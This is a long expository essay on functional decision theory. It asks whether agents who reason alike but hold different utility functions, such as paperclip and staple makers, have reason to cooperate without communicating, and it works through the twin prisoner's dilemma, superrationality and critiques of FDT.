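# Subjunctive dependence between agents with different utility functions

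## The question and the concepts it uses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most theories evaluate the agent's act. Functional decision theory (FDT) instead evaluates the output of the function the agent computes in choosing, and counts the effects of that output wherever the same function is computed. When two agents compute the same function, supposing a different output for one means supposing it for the other as well. The theory's founders call this relation between the agents' choices subjunctive dependence. Two such agents may each have a reason to cooperate even if they can't communicate or otherwise affect each other.

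In the usual examples, both agents have the same goals. It is much less clear what happens when two agents reason alike but have different utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes). Two proposals for cooperation at a distance depend on the answer. In acausal trade, agents exchange benefits by inferring what the other will do. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent promotes the goals of similar reasoners elsewhere in a very large universe because doing so is evidence that they promote its own.

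### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) opens with a version in which an agent plays against her psychological twin. The two cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she takes $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know they reason in the same way and from the same considerations. The dollars stand for utility, so they already include everything each player cares about.

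Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it causes. Her act has no effect in the other room, so she holds her twin's choice fixed. Defecting then raises her payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000 if her twin cooperates and from nothing to $1,000 if her twin defects, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they leave with $1,000 each.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by what it is evidence for. Her twin reasons as she does, so if she learned that she had cooperated, she would conclude that the twin had very probably cooperated too and expect to receive $1,000,000. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect $1,000, so she cooperates.

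A follower of FDT also cooperates, but she asks a different question. She treats her deliberation as computing a function that her twin is also computing, and asks which output of that function would have the best results. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She does not consider cases where the function gives her one output and her twin another.

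EDT and FDT recommend different acts when an act is evidence for something that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if either the house is clean and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or the house has termites and she will refuse. Once she holds the letter, paying would prove that the house is clean, so a follower of EDT pays. A follower of FDT refuses, because no output of her decision function affects whether the house has termites. The example matters for agents with different goals because their choices can easily correlate even when they compute no function in common.

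### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviours of both "subjunctively depend" on that function. Their example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 in each and one shows 7336, the other almost certainly shows 7336 too, although no signal has passed between them. The calculators may differ in design and need not have a common origin, since one that aliens made at the far end of the universe would show the same sum. The chance that a cosmic ray spoils one of the displays weakens the link but does not remove it. A person who predicts someone's choice from an accurate model of her reasoning is like the second calculator, because the prediction and the choice depend on the same function.

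Mere correlation is different from subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

The definition is harder to apply to decisions than to sums. A function that returns "cooperate" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so an agent who imagines it returning "defect" imagines something as impossible as a different value for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and grant that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such suppositions. Their formal treatment gives the agent a complete map of what depends on what, and they describe constructing that map from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Levinstein likewise leave to future work the question of when two algorithms count as similar, even though the second player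 in their twin case runs only "a close approximation" of the first player's algorithm. FDT's verdict depends on the missing theory when two agents are alike in some respects and unlike in others, though not when they are exact twins.

### Superrationality

The idea that like reasoners should expect to choose alike is older than FDT. For a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter asked twenty friends each to send a single letter, C or D, as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 apiece, two defectors would earn $1 apiece, and a defector would earn $5 against a cooperator, who would get nothing. Universal cooperation was therefore worth $57 to each player and universal defection $19. He told his friends to aim only to earn as much as possible for themselves. He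 argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to everyone who reasons correctly, so the only possible outcomes are all C and all D, and each player prefers $57 to $19. He called players superrational when they are rational, rely on one another's rationality, rely on one another to rely on it, and so on without end. Fourteen of the twenty defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Hofstadter blamed his friends rather than his argument, which does concern ideal reasoners. But the split shows that clever people in identical situations can be far from choosing alike.

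He supports the argument with two comparisons that have different implications for agents with different goals. A schoolgirl in one American county and a schoolboy in another will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, whatever they want. He also imagines a friend, Jane, who shares your taste in music. You would like her to go to the concert you have to miss so that she can tell you about it, but she won't, because your shared taste draws you both to the other concert. So a difference in goals need not disturb the match between two reasoners if cooperating is like long division, but it is the sort of thing that would if cooperating is like picking a concert.

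### Two factories

In both games the players' goals match, but only from each player's own standpoint. Soares and Levinstein stipulate that both twins "rank the outcomes the same way", with "I defect and she cooperates" at the top. Each twin wants the money for herself, so they would disagree about which of them should have the $1,001,000. Such a goal is indexical, meaning that two people can share it and still prefer different states of the world.

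In the next case, the players still reason identically but want different things. Alice wants paperclips to exist and Bob wants staples to exist, but each runs a factory better suited to making what the other wants. Alice's can make 2 paperclips or 6 staples, and Bob's can make 2 staples or 6 paperclips. Each cares only about the total number of their preferred item in the world, no matter who makes it. They cannot communicate, and each knows all of this about the other, including that the other weighs evidence and options by the same rules. To "help" is to make what the other wants.

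| | Bob helps | Bob does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | 6 paperclips, 6 staples | 0 paperclips, 8 staples |
| Alice does not help | 8 paperclips, 0 staples | 2 paperclips, 2 staples |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines a game as having this form when T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff of a lone defector, R that of each player when both cooperate, P that of each when both defect, and S that of a lone cooperator. For Alice and for Bob, the numbers are 8 > 6 > 2 > 0. The payoffs also satisfy R ≥ ½(T + S), since 6 is more than 4, so the two can't both do better than mutual help by each privately tossing a coin to decide whether to help. The ordering compares each agent's payoffs only with that agent's other payoffs, so it doesn't matter that paperclips and staples have no common unit. The encyclopedia gives the example of a swap of caps. Bill has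 a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would like two caps best of all. Both gain if they exchange, but each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does.

Earlier work also describes dilemmas between players with nothing in common. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky set humanity against a being that wants only paperclips. Both sides want a substance that can cure a fatal disease or be used to make paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves 2 billion people and yields 2 paperclips, while mutual defection saves 1 billion and yields 1. A lone defector gets 3 billion lives or 3 paperclips and leaves the other side with none. Yudkowsky wanted to remove the sympathy that readers feel for a fellow prisoner, so that defecting against a cooperator would look like the better outcome, as the payoffs require. The factory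 case assumes that the players reason alike, which Yudkowsky did not stipulate, so the only remaining question is how much that similarity is worth.

### How much dependence is enough

Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will help with probability p if she helps and with probability q if she does not. Helping gets her 6 paperclips when Bob helps and none when he doesn't, so she expects 6p. Making her own paperclips gets her 8 when Bob helps and 2 when he doesn't, so she expects 8q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + 6q. Helping is better when

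6p > 2 + 6q, or equivalently 6(p − q) > 2.

The degree of dependence, c = p − q, is how much more probable Alice thinks Bob's help is if she helps than if she does not. The condition becomes 6c > 2, so she should help when c is greater than 1/3. If she puts p at 0.7 and q at 0.3, she expects 4.2 paperclips from helping and 3.8 from not helping. If she puts p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, she expects 3.6 from helping and 4.4 from not helping, so she should keep her factory on paperclips.

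Only the difference between p and q matters here, because Alice gives up 2 paperclips by helping whatever Bob does, and his help is worth 6 to her whatever she does. Each of them can add 6 to the other's total by giving up 2 from their own. The ratio of these amounts, 3, is their leverage, and in a symmetric case like this one the threshold is its inverse, 1/3. The threshold is much lower for the twins. Cooperating costs each of them $1,000 and the other's cooperation is worth $1,000,000, so any c above 1/1000 is enough. Some dilemmas don't have a single threshold. With the payoffs that Hofstadter offered, and only two players, the condition is 3c > 1 + q, so a player who already expects the other to cooperate needs more dependence for cooperating to be the better choice.

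What c measures depends on the theory. As Yudkowsky and Soares present them, all three theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility but differ in the hypothetical scenario she uses to evaluate each option. A follower of CDT varies her act and its effects. A follower of EDT conditions on her act, so c is a difference between two ordinary conditional probabilities. A follower of FDT varies the output of her decision function and everything that subjunctively depends on it. EDT and FDT can give different values of c for the same pair of agents. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* gives an example in which two players run different approximations of one theory. If one player's approximation had a different output, the other's would not change with it, so FDT gives no reason to cooperate, though the conditional probabilities may still give one.

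### Four answers

The short statements of FDT leave room for dispute about Alice and Bob. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory, published *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* in 2017. In it, two agents who know that they both follow FDT cooperate because each runs the same decision-making procedure. Alice and Bob seem to fit that description. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein describe an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", so the shared function could be the algorithm alone or the whole combination. The journal version of that paper (Levinstein and Soares 2020) refers to multiple implementations of the same mathematical function, which leaves open what makes Alice's function the same as Bob's. There are four main answers to that question.

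- Goals are part of the decision function. Alice's function is about paperclips and Bob's is about staples, so they are two functions, and a different output from hers implies nothing about his. For a follower of FDT, c is 0. The formula by which Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory points this way.
- Goals are an input to a procedure that both agents share, much as 6288 and 1048 are inputs to addition. What the procedure settles is how to treat a distant agent who reasons the same way, whatever either of them happens to want. If Alice's helping is the counterpart of Bob's, c can be close to 1.
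- Dependence is a matter of evidence, and no shared function is necessary. The value of c is however much Alice's own choice ought to move her estimate of Bob's. A difference in goals may lower it, but by an amount that one has to estimate case by case.
- Dependence holds mostly between agents with the same goals. Some may reach across a difference in goals, but too little to carry the weight that cooperation would put on it.

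None of these gives a follower of CDT a reason to help. Nothing Alice does in her factory causes anything in Bob's, so for her p and q are equal, c is 0, and making staples leaves her with 2 fewer paperclips.

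## The view that goals are part of the decision function

The strict view, that Alice and Bob run two different decision functions, has its best support in the formula that defines FDT.

### How goals enter the formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write the formula as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- P is a probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs. It covers ordinary facts and also the outputs of mathematical functions, so it might contain a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336.
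- G is a graph of what depends on what, logically as well as causally.
- x is what the agent has observed, and a is an act open to her.
- V is how good the outcome is for her.
- The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, updates whatever depends on that variable according to G, and leaves the rest alone.
- E is the expected value of V after that change, and argmax picks the act that makes it highest.

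FDT(P, G, x) appears twice with two meanings. On the left it is the act the agent chooses. On the right it names a variable in her model, which stands for the output of the procedure on exactly these inputs. She supposes that this variable has the value "cooperate", works out what else would be different, and does the same for "defect".

The formula represents an agent's goals in V, a variable in P that Yudkowsky and Soares define as the agent's utility function applied to the outcome, rather than in a separate input. An agent with different goals therefore has a different P and intervenes on a variable with a different name. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about every fact, but V counts paperclips in Alice's distribution, P₁, and staples in Bob's, P₂. Alice asks what would follow if FDT(P₁, G, x) had a different value, while Bob asks the same about FDT(P₂, G, x).

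Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to a difference in goals when they discuss the smoking lesion. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone who loves it, and survival is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the love of smoking as part of the agent's utility function, so their agent, Fiona, has one utility function if she has the lesion and another, which values smoking at −$1, if she doesn't. She can't tell which one she has. They conclude that "there are also two decision functions she could be running".

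Let p be the probability that she has the lesion, and q the probability that the function without the lesion would choose to smoke. When Fiona in fact has the lesion, her two options come out as

smoking: p × 11,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

refraining: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

Smoking is better by 1,000p, so Fiona smokes. q is the same in both lines, which is what matters for Alice and Bob. Fiona supposes a different output for one function and leaves the other's probability of smoking unchanged, although the two functions differ only in the value they assign to smoking.

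The smoking lesion passage supports the strict view more directly than any other in the two founding papers, but it isn't decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and discuss it only for its historical significance. The two functions belong to two people Fiona might be, rather than to two players who could benefit each other. More importantly, the functions are independent because Yudkowsky and Soares drew no link between them in G, and the formula is compatible with one. So the strict view adds to the formula the claim that functions with different goals have no link between them in G.

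### Where the founders place goals

The founders are less consistent in their prose about whether goals are part of the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as rules and methods for "taking a set of beliefs and goals and selecting an action", which makes goals an input. Soares and Levinstein first combine the algorithm with the agent's utilities, but later in the same paper they treat the utility function as an input to FDT, along with a graph and a probability distribution, and these inputs fully determine its output. The identical rankings of the twins in their prisoner's dilemma are only weak evidence that dependence requires shared goals, because the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma without those rankings.

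These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A procedure has no output until it has all its inputs, and FDT tells an agent to suppose a different output. Soares and Levinstein accordingly claim that copies of a function move in lock-step on a given input, so that if one copy gave a certain output on that input, the others would too. A defender of the strict view can therefore grant that goals are an input and still deny that Alice's choice has any bearing on Bob's.

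### Same procedure, different sum

On the strict view, Alice and Bob are like two calculators of the same model with different sums entered. If someone in Paris enters 6288 + 1048 and someone in Tokyo enters 120 + 45, the calculators follow the same procedure, but the 7336 in Paris does not determine the 165 in Tokyo. Likewise, Alice and Bob follow the same rules with different goals as inputs, paperclips for her and staples for him, so her decision does not determine his.

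In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the counterfactual, the calculator in Paris keeps its design and only the answer to its sum changes. One might object that if it had shown 7337, the most likely reason would be a design fault, and then the calculator in Tokyo would be wrong as well. But this supposes a different procedure, which Yudkowsky and Soares rule out. An agent who follows FDT asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" They also consider a variant theory in which the agent imagines having a different decision function, and reject it because she would still have to work out what her predictors would do if her actual function behaved differently.

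This argument doesn't depend on whether goals count as part of the function. A machine that can only add 1048 to its input does the same thing as a machine that adds any two numbers, when the second number is 1048. In the same way, "Alice's paperclip function" and "the shared function, with paperclips as its goal" describe the same computation. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek complains that little is said about what decision algorithms are, and offers a definition that places goals outside them. He defines a decision situation as the agent's credences, options and utility function. An algorithm takes a situation and an option and returns an expected value, so CDT and EDT are themselves algorithms. Alice and Bob can share an algorithm in this sense. But in Kocurek's version of FDT, Alice supposes only that the algorithm ranks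 a certain act highest in *her* situation. Her supposition doesn't cover Bob's situation, which contains a different utility function.

In the two-factory case, then, Alice's estimate of Bob's choice doesn't change when she supposes that her own function returns "help". So p equals q and c is 0. Even if she is 90% sure that Bob will help, she expects 5.4 from helping and 7.4 from keeping her factory on paperclips. Bob's calculation is the same, so neither helps, and each gets 2 of what they want instead of 6. The result would be different if Bob predicted Alice from an accurate model of her, since a predictor doesn't have to share the goals of the person it predicts.

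This result is awkward for a theory whose founders judge decision theories by how much utility their followers achieve. Two followers of EDT who put c above 1/3 would get 6 each. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival, and on the strict view the two factories look like a candidate. But a defender can answer that a dependence's benefits are no evidence that it exists. The homeowner with the termite letter would also benefit if paying could rid her house of termites, but it can't, and FDT rightly recommends against paying.

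### Room numbers and imperfect twins

More seriously, the same argument seems to separate agents whom the founders treat as linked. If the psychological twins are in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and each sees her number, their observations differ, so one twin intervenes on FDT(P, G, room 1) while the other's choice depends on FDT(P, G, room 2).

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with a difference of this kind in the transparent Newcomb problem. In that problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a see-through box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Fiona's graph has separate variables for her choice on seeing a full box and her choice on seeing an empty one, and she holds the second fixed when she supposes an output for the first. If the twins did the same, a number on the door would make c equal to 0 and they would both defect. A difference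 in memories, which any two people have, would have the same effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares clearly want FDT to apply more widely than this. In one of their cases, ten agents each decide whether to pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all follow FDT, they all vote, because each recognises that the others will reason the same way. In another, Fiona hates exercise but wants to be fit. She goes to the gym this week because, if there are "no relevant differences" between this week's decision and next week's, she should expect to make the same choice both times. But next week she will remember having gone.

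Soares and Levinstein go further by considering a twin who only approximates the other's algorithm. An approximation is a different function if it gives a different output on even one input. They hold that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of you, her output and yours should still covary in the scenarios you imagine. They also admit that FDT needs a fuller theory of similarity between functions to succeed. So FDT's founders accept dependence between two distinct functions. Defenders of the strict view can't infer that c is 0 just because Alice and Bob compute different functions. They also have to explain why a difference in goals breaks the link when a difference in precision only weakens it.

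Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer in their footnotes. In the version of FDT they prefer, the agent chooses a policy, which is a mapping from observations to acts, and intervenes on the function that produces the policy. Twins with the same P and G then share that function whatever number each sees on her door, and can settle on "cooperate in either room". Differences in memory also stop mattering, to the extent that memories count as observations. Differences in goals still matter, because V remains in P. But this answer requires a sharp line between what an agent has observed and what she wants, and the footnotes contain no argument for drawing it there. If Alice treated her own wants as something she had observed about herself, she could choose a single policy that covers both wanting paperclips and wanting staples, and the strict view would no longer apply. Choosing policies also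 doesn't help with approximate twins, whose functions differ before either has observed anything.

Another reply is that only inputs that matter to the choice count, as the phrase "no relevant differences" suggests. A room number makes cooperation no better or worse, so it isn't a relevant difference between the twins. Goals usually do matter. Fiona, for example, would smoke with one utility function and refrain with the other. But whether Alice's goal matters depends on whether it is changed alone or together with other inputs. If only her goal changed, so that she wanted staples, her dilemma would disappear, because she could make 6 staples in her own factory. If her goal and her factory both changed to match Bob's, and his to match hers, she would face the same payoffs as before and have the same reasons for and against helping. To keep c at 0, a defender has to vary the inputs one at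 a time, and would need an argument for doing so.

One could also treat approximation as error. An imperfect copy of Alice's function would then compute the same function but sometimes get the wrong answer, and the link would weaken as errors became more frequent. Bob is not a faulty copy of Alice, so c would still be 0. This account suits predictors, which model a particular person. It is less convincing for two players who each run their own rough version of a theory, since neither is a copy of the other. If one instead treats both players as rough copies of the exact theory, then Alice and Bob are rough copies of it too, and one still has to show that their different goals give them different functions.

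A defender could also leave similarity open, as Soares and Levinstein do, but then can't say that c is 0 for Alice and Bob, or that it is close to 1, without an account of similarity. The value of c would then depend largely on what that account compares. Kocurek mentions but sets aside a finer notion of algorithm, on which several algorithms can have the same inputs and outputs. If we build in the goals and compare only outputs, Alice's and Bob's functions are very different, since in most situations she would make paperclips where he would make staples. If we compare the steps by which they reach a decision, the functions are almost identical and differ only in what V counts.

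### Critics on the underspecified function

Critics who are not thinking about goals in particular have raised the same gap. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published the objections he had made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. One concerns two decision problems for which FDT in fact recommends B and B′. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT recommended A for the first problem can hold fixed that it recommends B′ for the second. If she can't, he points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. His question applies to Alice and Bob if a change of goals makes a different decision problem. On the strict view, the agent can hold the second output fixed, but FDT as stated doesn't settle the question.

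Arithmetic doesn't supply it either. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Adding one to either side of a sum adds one to the total, so 6288 + 1049 would have to be 7338 and, counting down, 6288 + 0 would have to be 6289. We would have to either change every sum that begins with 6288 or break the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty in their example because both calculators compute the same sum.

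Schwarz and Kocurek both prefer a supposition that isn't mathematically impossible. Schwarz suggests "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Kocurek suggests supposing that the agent's algorithm, whatever it is, favours A. Kocurek argues that this preserves FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has information about the agent's algorithm. But this supposition seems to weaken the case for cooperating with a distant twin, even one with identical goals. If Alice had a different algorithm, a stranger who happened to share her actual one would still have the algorithm he has now. Dependence between twins who have never interacted therefore seems to require the impossible supposition, and with it an answer to Schwarz's question about how far that supposition's effects extend.

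Schwarz's best-known case shows a drawback of the strict answer. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have the child, and that followers of FDT therefore have much worse lives here than followers of CDT. A reader commented on the post that the father's choice must have been different, because the father's existence didn't depend on it as the son's does, and that any such difference removes the link. Schwarz replied that he had supposed only that the son has reason to believe the choices were the same.

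On the strict view, the reader is right. The son wants himself to exist and the father had no such stake in the decision, so V differs between them and the father's choice doesn't depend on the son's. But V differs between the psychological twins in the same way, because each wants the money for herself. A defender who uses this reply has to explain why the twins should still cooperate.

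## The view that goals are an input to a shared procedure

The psychological twins are a problem for the view that a difference in goals makes two agents' choices independent. The opposite view starts from the same case. It holds that Alice and Bob run one procedure on different inputs, and that the procedure's output for Alice determines its output for Bob.

### Selfish twins

Each twin wants the money for herself, so if a utility function ranks states of the world, the twins have different utility functions. Yet every defender of FDT holds that their choices depend on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a twin who cooperates because she would be "personally better off", not because her twin would also gain. So two agents' choices can depend on each other even if the agents rank world states differently.

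A defender of the strict view can answer that the twins share the goal "that I get money" and apply it from two standpoints. But Alice and Bob can describe their goals this way too. Each wants as much as possible of "my good" to exist, and under that description their payoffs are identical.

Whether "maximise my good" is the same input for Alice and Bob depends on what gives "my good" its meaning. A twin can want money for herself without knowing which room she is in. Her location determines whom "I" refers to, and her mind need not contain anything that her twin's lacks. But Alice's good is paperclips because her mind contains "paperclips" where Bob's contains "staples". This difference between the two cases is the strict view's best reply.

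Suppose, though, that each agent has a sealed envelope that names their good. Alice wants as much as possible of whatever her envelope names. She knows that her factory can make 2 of her own good or 6 of Bob's, and that Bob is in the same position. The two now differ no more than the twins did, so FDT tells both to help and each expects 6. They then open the envelopes, and Alice reads "paperclips", which changes none of the payoffs. If reading the word gave her a different function from Bob's, both would go back to making their own good and get 2, and she would have done better to leave the envelope shut. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise EDT because its followers would sometimes pay to avoid information, and they claim that followers of FDT never assign negative value to information, so they could not accept this result. In the version of FDT they prefer, Alice chooses a policy that covers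 whatever the envelope might say, so she still helps after reading it.

On the strict view, then, an Alice who learned from an envelope that she was working for paperclips helps, and an Alice who has always wanted paperclips does not, although both face the same payoffs. A defender can accept this, because the first Alice has had one goal throughout and the envelope only told her a fact about the world. But then Alice and Bob are separated by never having had to learn what they were working for, not by the difference between paperclips and staples.

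Another construction puts the difference in goals outside the reasoner. In subjective implication decision theory, a relative of EDT, an agent believes that it runs on a certain computer, C, and chooses the action that its beliefs imply will bring the most reward. In this theory's version of the twin dilemma, a second computer, C′, starts in the same state and follows the same dynamics. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. Both computers receive the same observations until the rewards arrive, so they must give the same output. The agent concludes that C′ will make the same choice it does, so it expects 10 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

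The set-up allows C′ to receive a different reward from C, so C's reward could be tied to a count of paperclips and C′'s to a count of staples without making the inference from one output to the other any less secure. The theory also doesn't require anyone to suppose that a mathematical function returned something it doesn't return. It has two drawbacks. Its followers pay the predictor who sends the termite letter, as followers of EDT do. And the inference holds only while the observations match, so it fails if someone tells C that it is working for paperclips and C′ that it is working for staples. Alice knows her goal, and she wants paperclips themselves, not a signal that counts them. The theory deliberately leaves goals about unobservable things for later work.

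### Renaming the goods

So the defender of a shared procedure has to show that the dependence survives Alice's knowledge that her good is paperclips. Let D be a procedure with three inputs: the agent's own goal, the other agent's goal, and a table of payoffs. It returns "keep", meaning that the agent makes its own good, or "help". Written from either agent's standpoint, the table for the two factories is the same:

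| | The other helps | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| I help | 6 of mine, 6 of theirs | 0 of mine, 8 of theirs |
| I keep | 8 of mine, 0 of theirs | 2 of mine, 2 of theirs |

Call this table T. Alice computes D(paperclips, staples, T) and Bob computes D(staples, paperclips, T). Now suppose that D is neutral, meaning that swapping the names of the goods never changes its answer. Then

D(paperclips, staples, T) = D(staples, paperclips, T)

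and Alice and Bob get the same answer, whatever it is. If the answer is "help", each gets 6. If it is "keep", each gets 2. An agent who runs D and asks which answer would be better for her own goal finds 6 against 2, so D returns "help". The degree of dependence is 1, and the threshold was only 1/3.

If D is neutral, Alice and Bob are like two people with calculators, one entering 6288 + 1048 in Paris and the other entering 1048 + 6288 in Tokyo. Order makes no difference to a sum, so if the Paris calculator shows 7336, the Tokyo one does too. On the strict view, Alice and Bob are like people entering unrelated sums.

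Neutrality is a substantial assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If the options are "make paperclips" and "make staples", Alice and Bob can both follow this rule exactly and both make paperclips, which gives her 8 and him nothing. Maximising expected utility is neutral, since it depends only on the numbers. People are less likely to be neutral. If whatever made Alice love paperclips also made her suspicious of strangers, the names of the goods would be a clue to how she reasons.

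The construction also assumes that both agents face the same table, so their inputs differ only in names, and that each knows the other runs D. FDT's founders, Yudkowsky and Soares, are willing to make the second assumption, though it may seem far-fetched for agents with nothing in common. They imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same normative decision theory, and suggest that mathematical structure might explain the convergence. The two species would be unlikely to want the same things, so the example suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a shared theory to matter even when goals differ. They don't say what the two species would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

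None of this yet gives Alice a reason to help. Two followers of CDT also run a neutral procedure, and both answer "keep", because each holds the other's answer fixed while she considers her own. When Alice supposes that D returns "help" to her, she also has to keep D neutral and let Bob's answer follow. At least one of D's two possible answers is logically impossible, and nothing determines which rules she must keep while she supposes it. Similarly, if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, then 1048 + 6288 would also be 7337 only if we kept the rule that order makes no difference. Someone who holds the strict view can accept that D is neutral, that the tables match and that both agents know it, and still let D's neutrality fail in the imagined case.

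*Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post by Wei Dai that anticipates much of FDT, gives some support for keeping the rule. Dai describes a decision algorithm with source code S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must choose an output. The algorithm should consider what would follow if S returned one output on X instead of another. Any program that calls S would receive that output. But Dai also counts effects on programs that are only logically related to S, such as one that always gives the same output as S, returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S on some inputs but not others. Bob's program is related to Alice's in a similar way, since it returns what hers would return with the names of the goods exchanged.

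If Dai is right to count such relations, the strict view misses a case. Goals could be part of the function, so that Alice and Bob compute different functions, and c could still be 1 because a rule of translation relates the two. Dai does build the algorithm's preferences into S. But the post gives no method for working out logical consequences. Dai leaves that to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem, so the post allows for dependence between translated programs without establishing it.

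### Lives against paperclips

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* is a harder test of the renaming argument, because one of the goods is human life. Humanity and a paperclip maximiser from another dimension each get a single chance to seize more of a substance that cures a deadly disease, and seizing it destroys some. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humanity can't bribe or threaten it with paperclips here. The two have never met before and will never meet again.

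| | The maximiser cooperates | The maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

If lives are counted in billions, the two sides have numerically identical payoffs, so one could rename "billions of lives" and "paperclips" just as one renames paperclips and staples. Humanity loses 1 billion lives by cooperating, whatever the maximiser does, and gains 2 billion if the maximiser cooperates. Humanity should therefore cooperate if c is above 1/2, which is a higher threshold than Alice's.

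Yudkowsky ended the post without an answer. When readers thought he was recommending defection, he replied that he hadn't said he would defect, and he later said he had hinted that he might cooperate. One reader gave the argument for a shared procedure almost in full, saying that two perfectly rational agents with different utility functions will both cooperate if each can verify the other's rationality, because their choices are "the outputs of equivalent computations". Another reader granted that the maximiser reasons as he does with a different value system, but saw only an endless regress of guesses about guesses and proposed choosing at random. If both sides tossed a coin, humanity would save 1.5 billion people on average, compared with 2 billion if both cooperated.

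A later exchange under the post shows the weak point. One participant argued that two rational players can't reach a one-sided outcome, so they must either both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation is better. Another objected that a machine that defects against a cooperator gets its best possible result, so it is hard to call it irrational. The objection succeeds if "rational" means only that each side maximises its own utility. Ruling out one-sided outcomes requires the further assumption that both sides run the same neutral procedure. That assumption is part of the description of Alice and Bob's case, but nothing in Yudkowsky's story establishes it for humanity and the maximiser.

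### Acts and labels

Even if the agents share a procedure, it matters what the procedure returns. Suppose it returns the same act to both agents, either "make paperclips" or "make staples". The world then has either 8 paperclips and no staples, or 8 staples and no paperclips. Mutual help can't occur, because it requires Alice to make staples while Bob makes paperclips. Alice would want the procedure to return "make paperclips", and Bob would want it to return "make staples". If it served each agent's goal, it would give them different acts, contrary to the assumption.

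The renaming construction avoids this because D returns a label, "help" or "keep", which each agent translates into an act in its own factory. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* provides one reason to match the agents' choices by this label rather than another. It introduces "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one's own decision relates to other agents' decisions that are true if the agents believe them. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe that each helps if and only if the other does. Each compares 6 for helping with 2 for keeping and helps, so the belief is true and the linking is self-confirming. Suppose instead that both believe they will make the same good. Alice thinks that if she makes paperclips Bob will too, which would give her 8, so she makes paperclips. By the same reasoning Bob makes staples, so the belief is false and the linking is not self-confirming.

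But agents who believe there is no link also pass Armstrong's test, since each keeps and the outcome is consistent with their belief. The test therefore shows that Alice and Bob could consistently treat "help" and "help" as corresponding choices, but not that they must. Armstrong's theory relies on agents openly promising to carry out such linkings, and Alice and Bob have no way to exchange promises.

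### Whole maps

The procedure might also return a whole map from inputs to outputs instead of a single choice. In Dai's first version of what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), the algorithm chooses an output for the input it has received. Dai revised this in February 2010 to handle cases in which copies of an agent must act differently. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B. They win a prize only if they choose different options. A copy that thinks only about its own input can't tell which option to take. If the algorithm chooses a map, it can pick "A on input 1, B on input 2", and both copies win.

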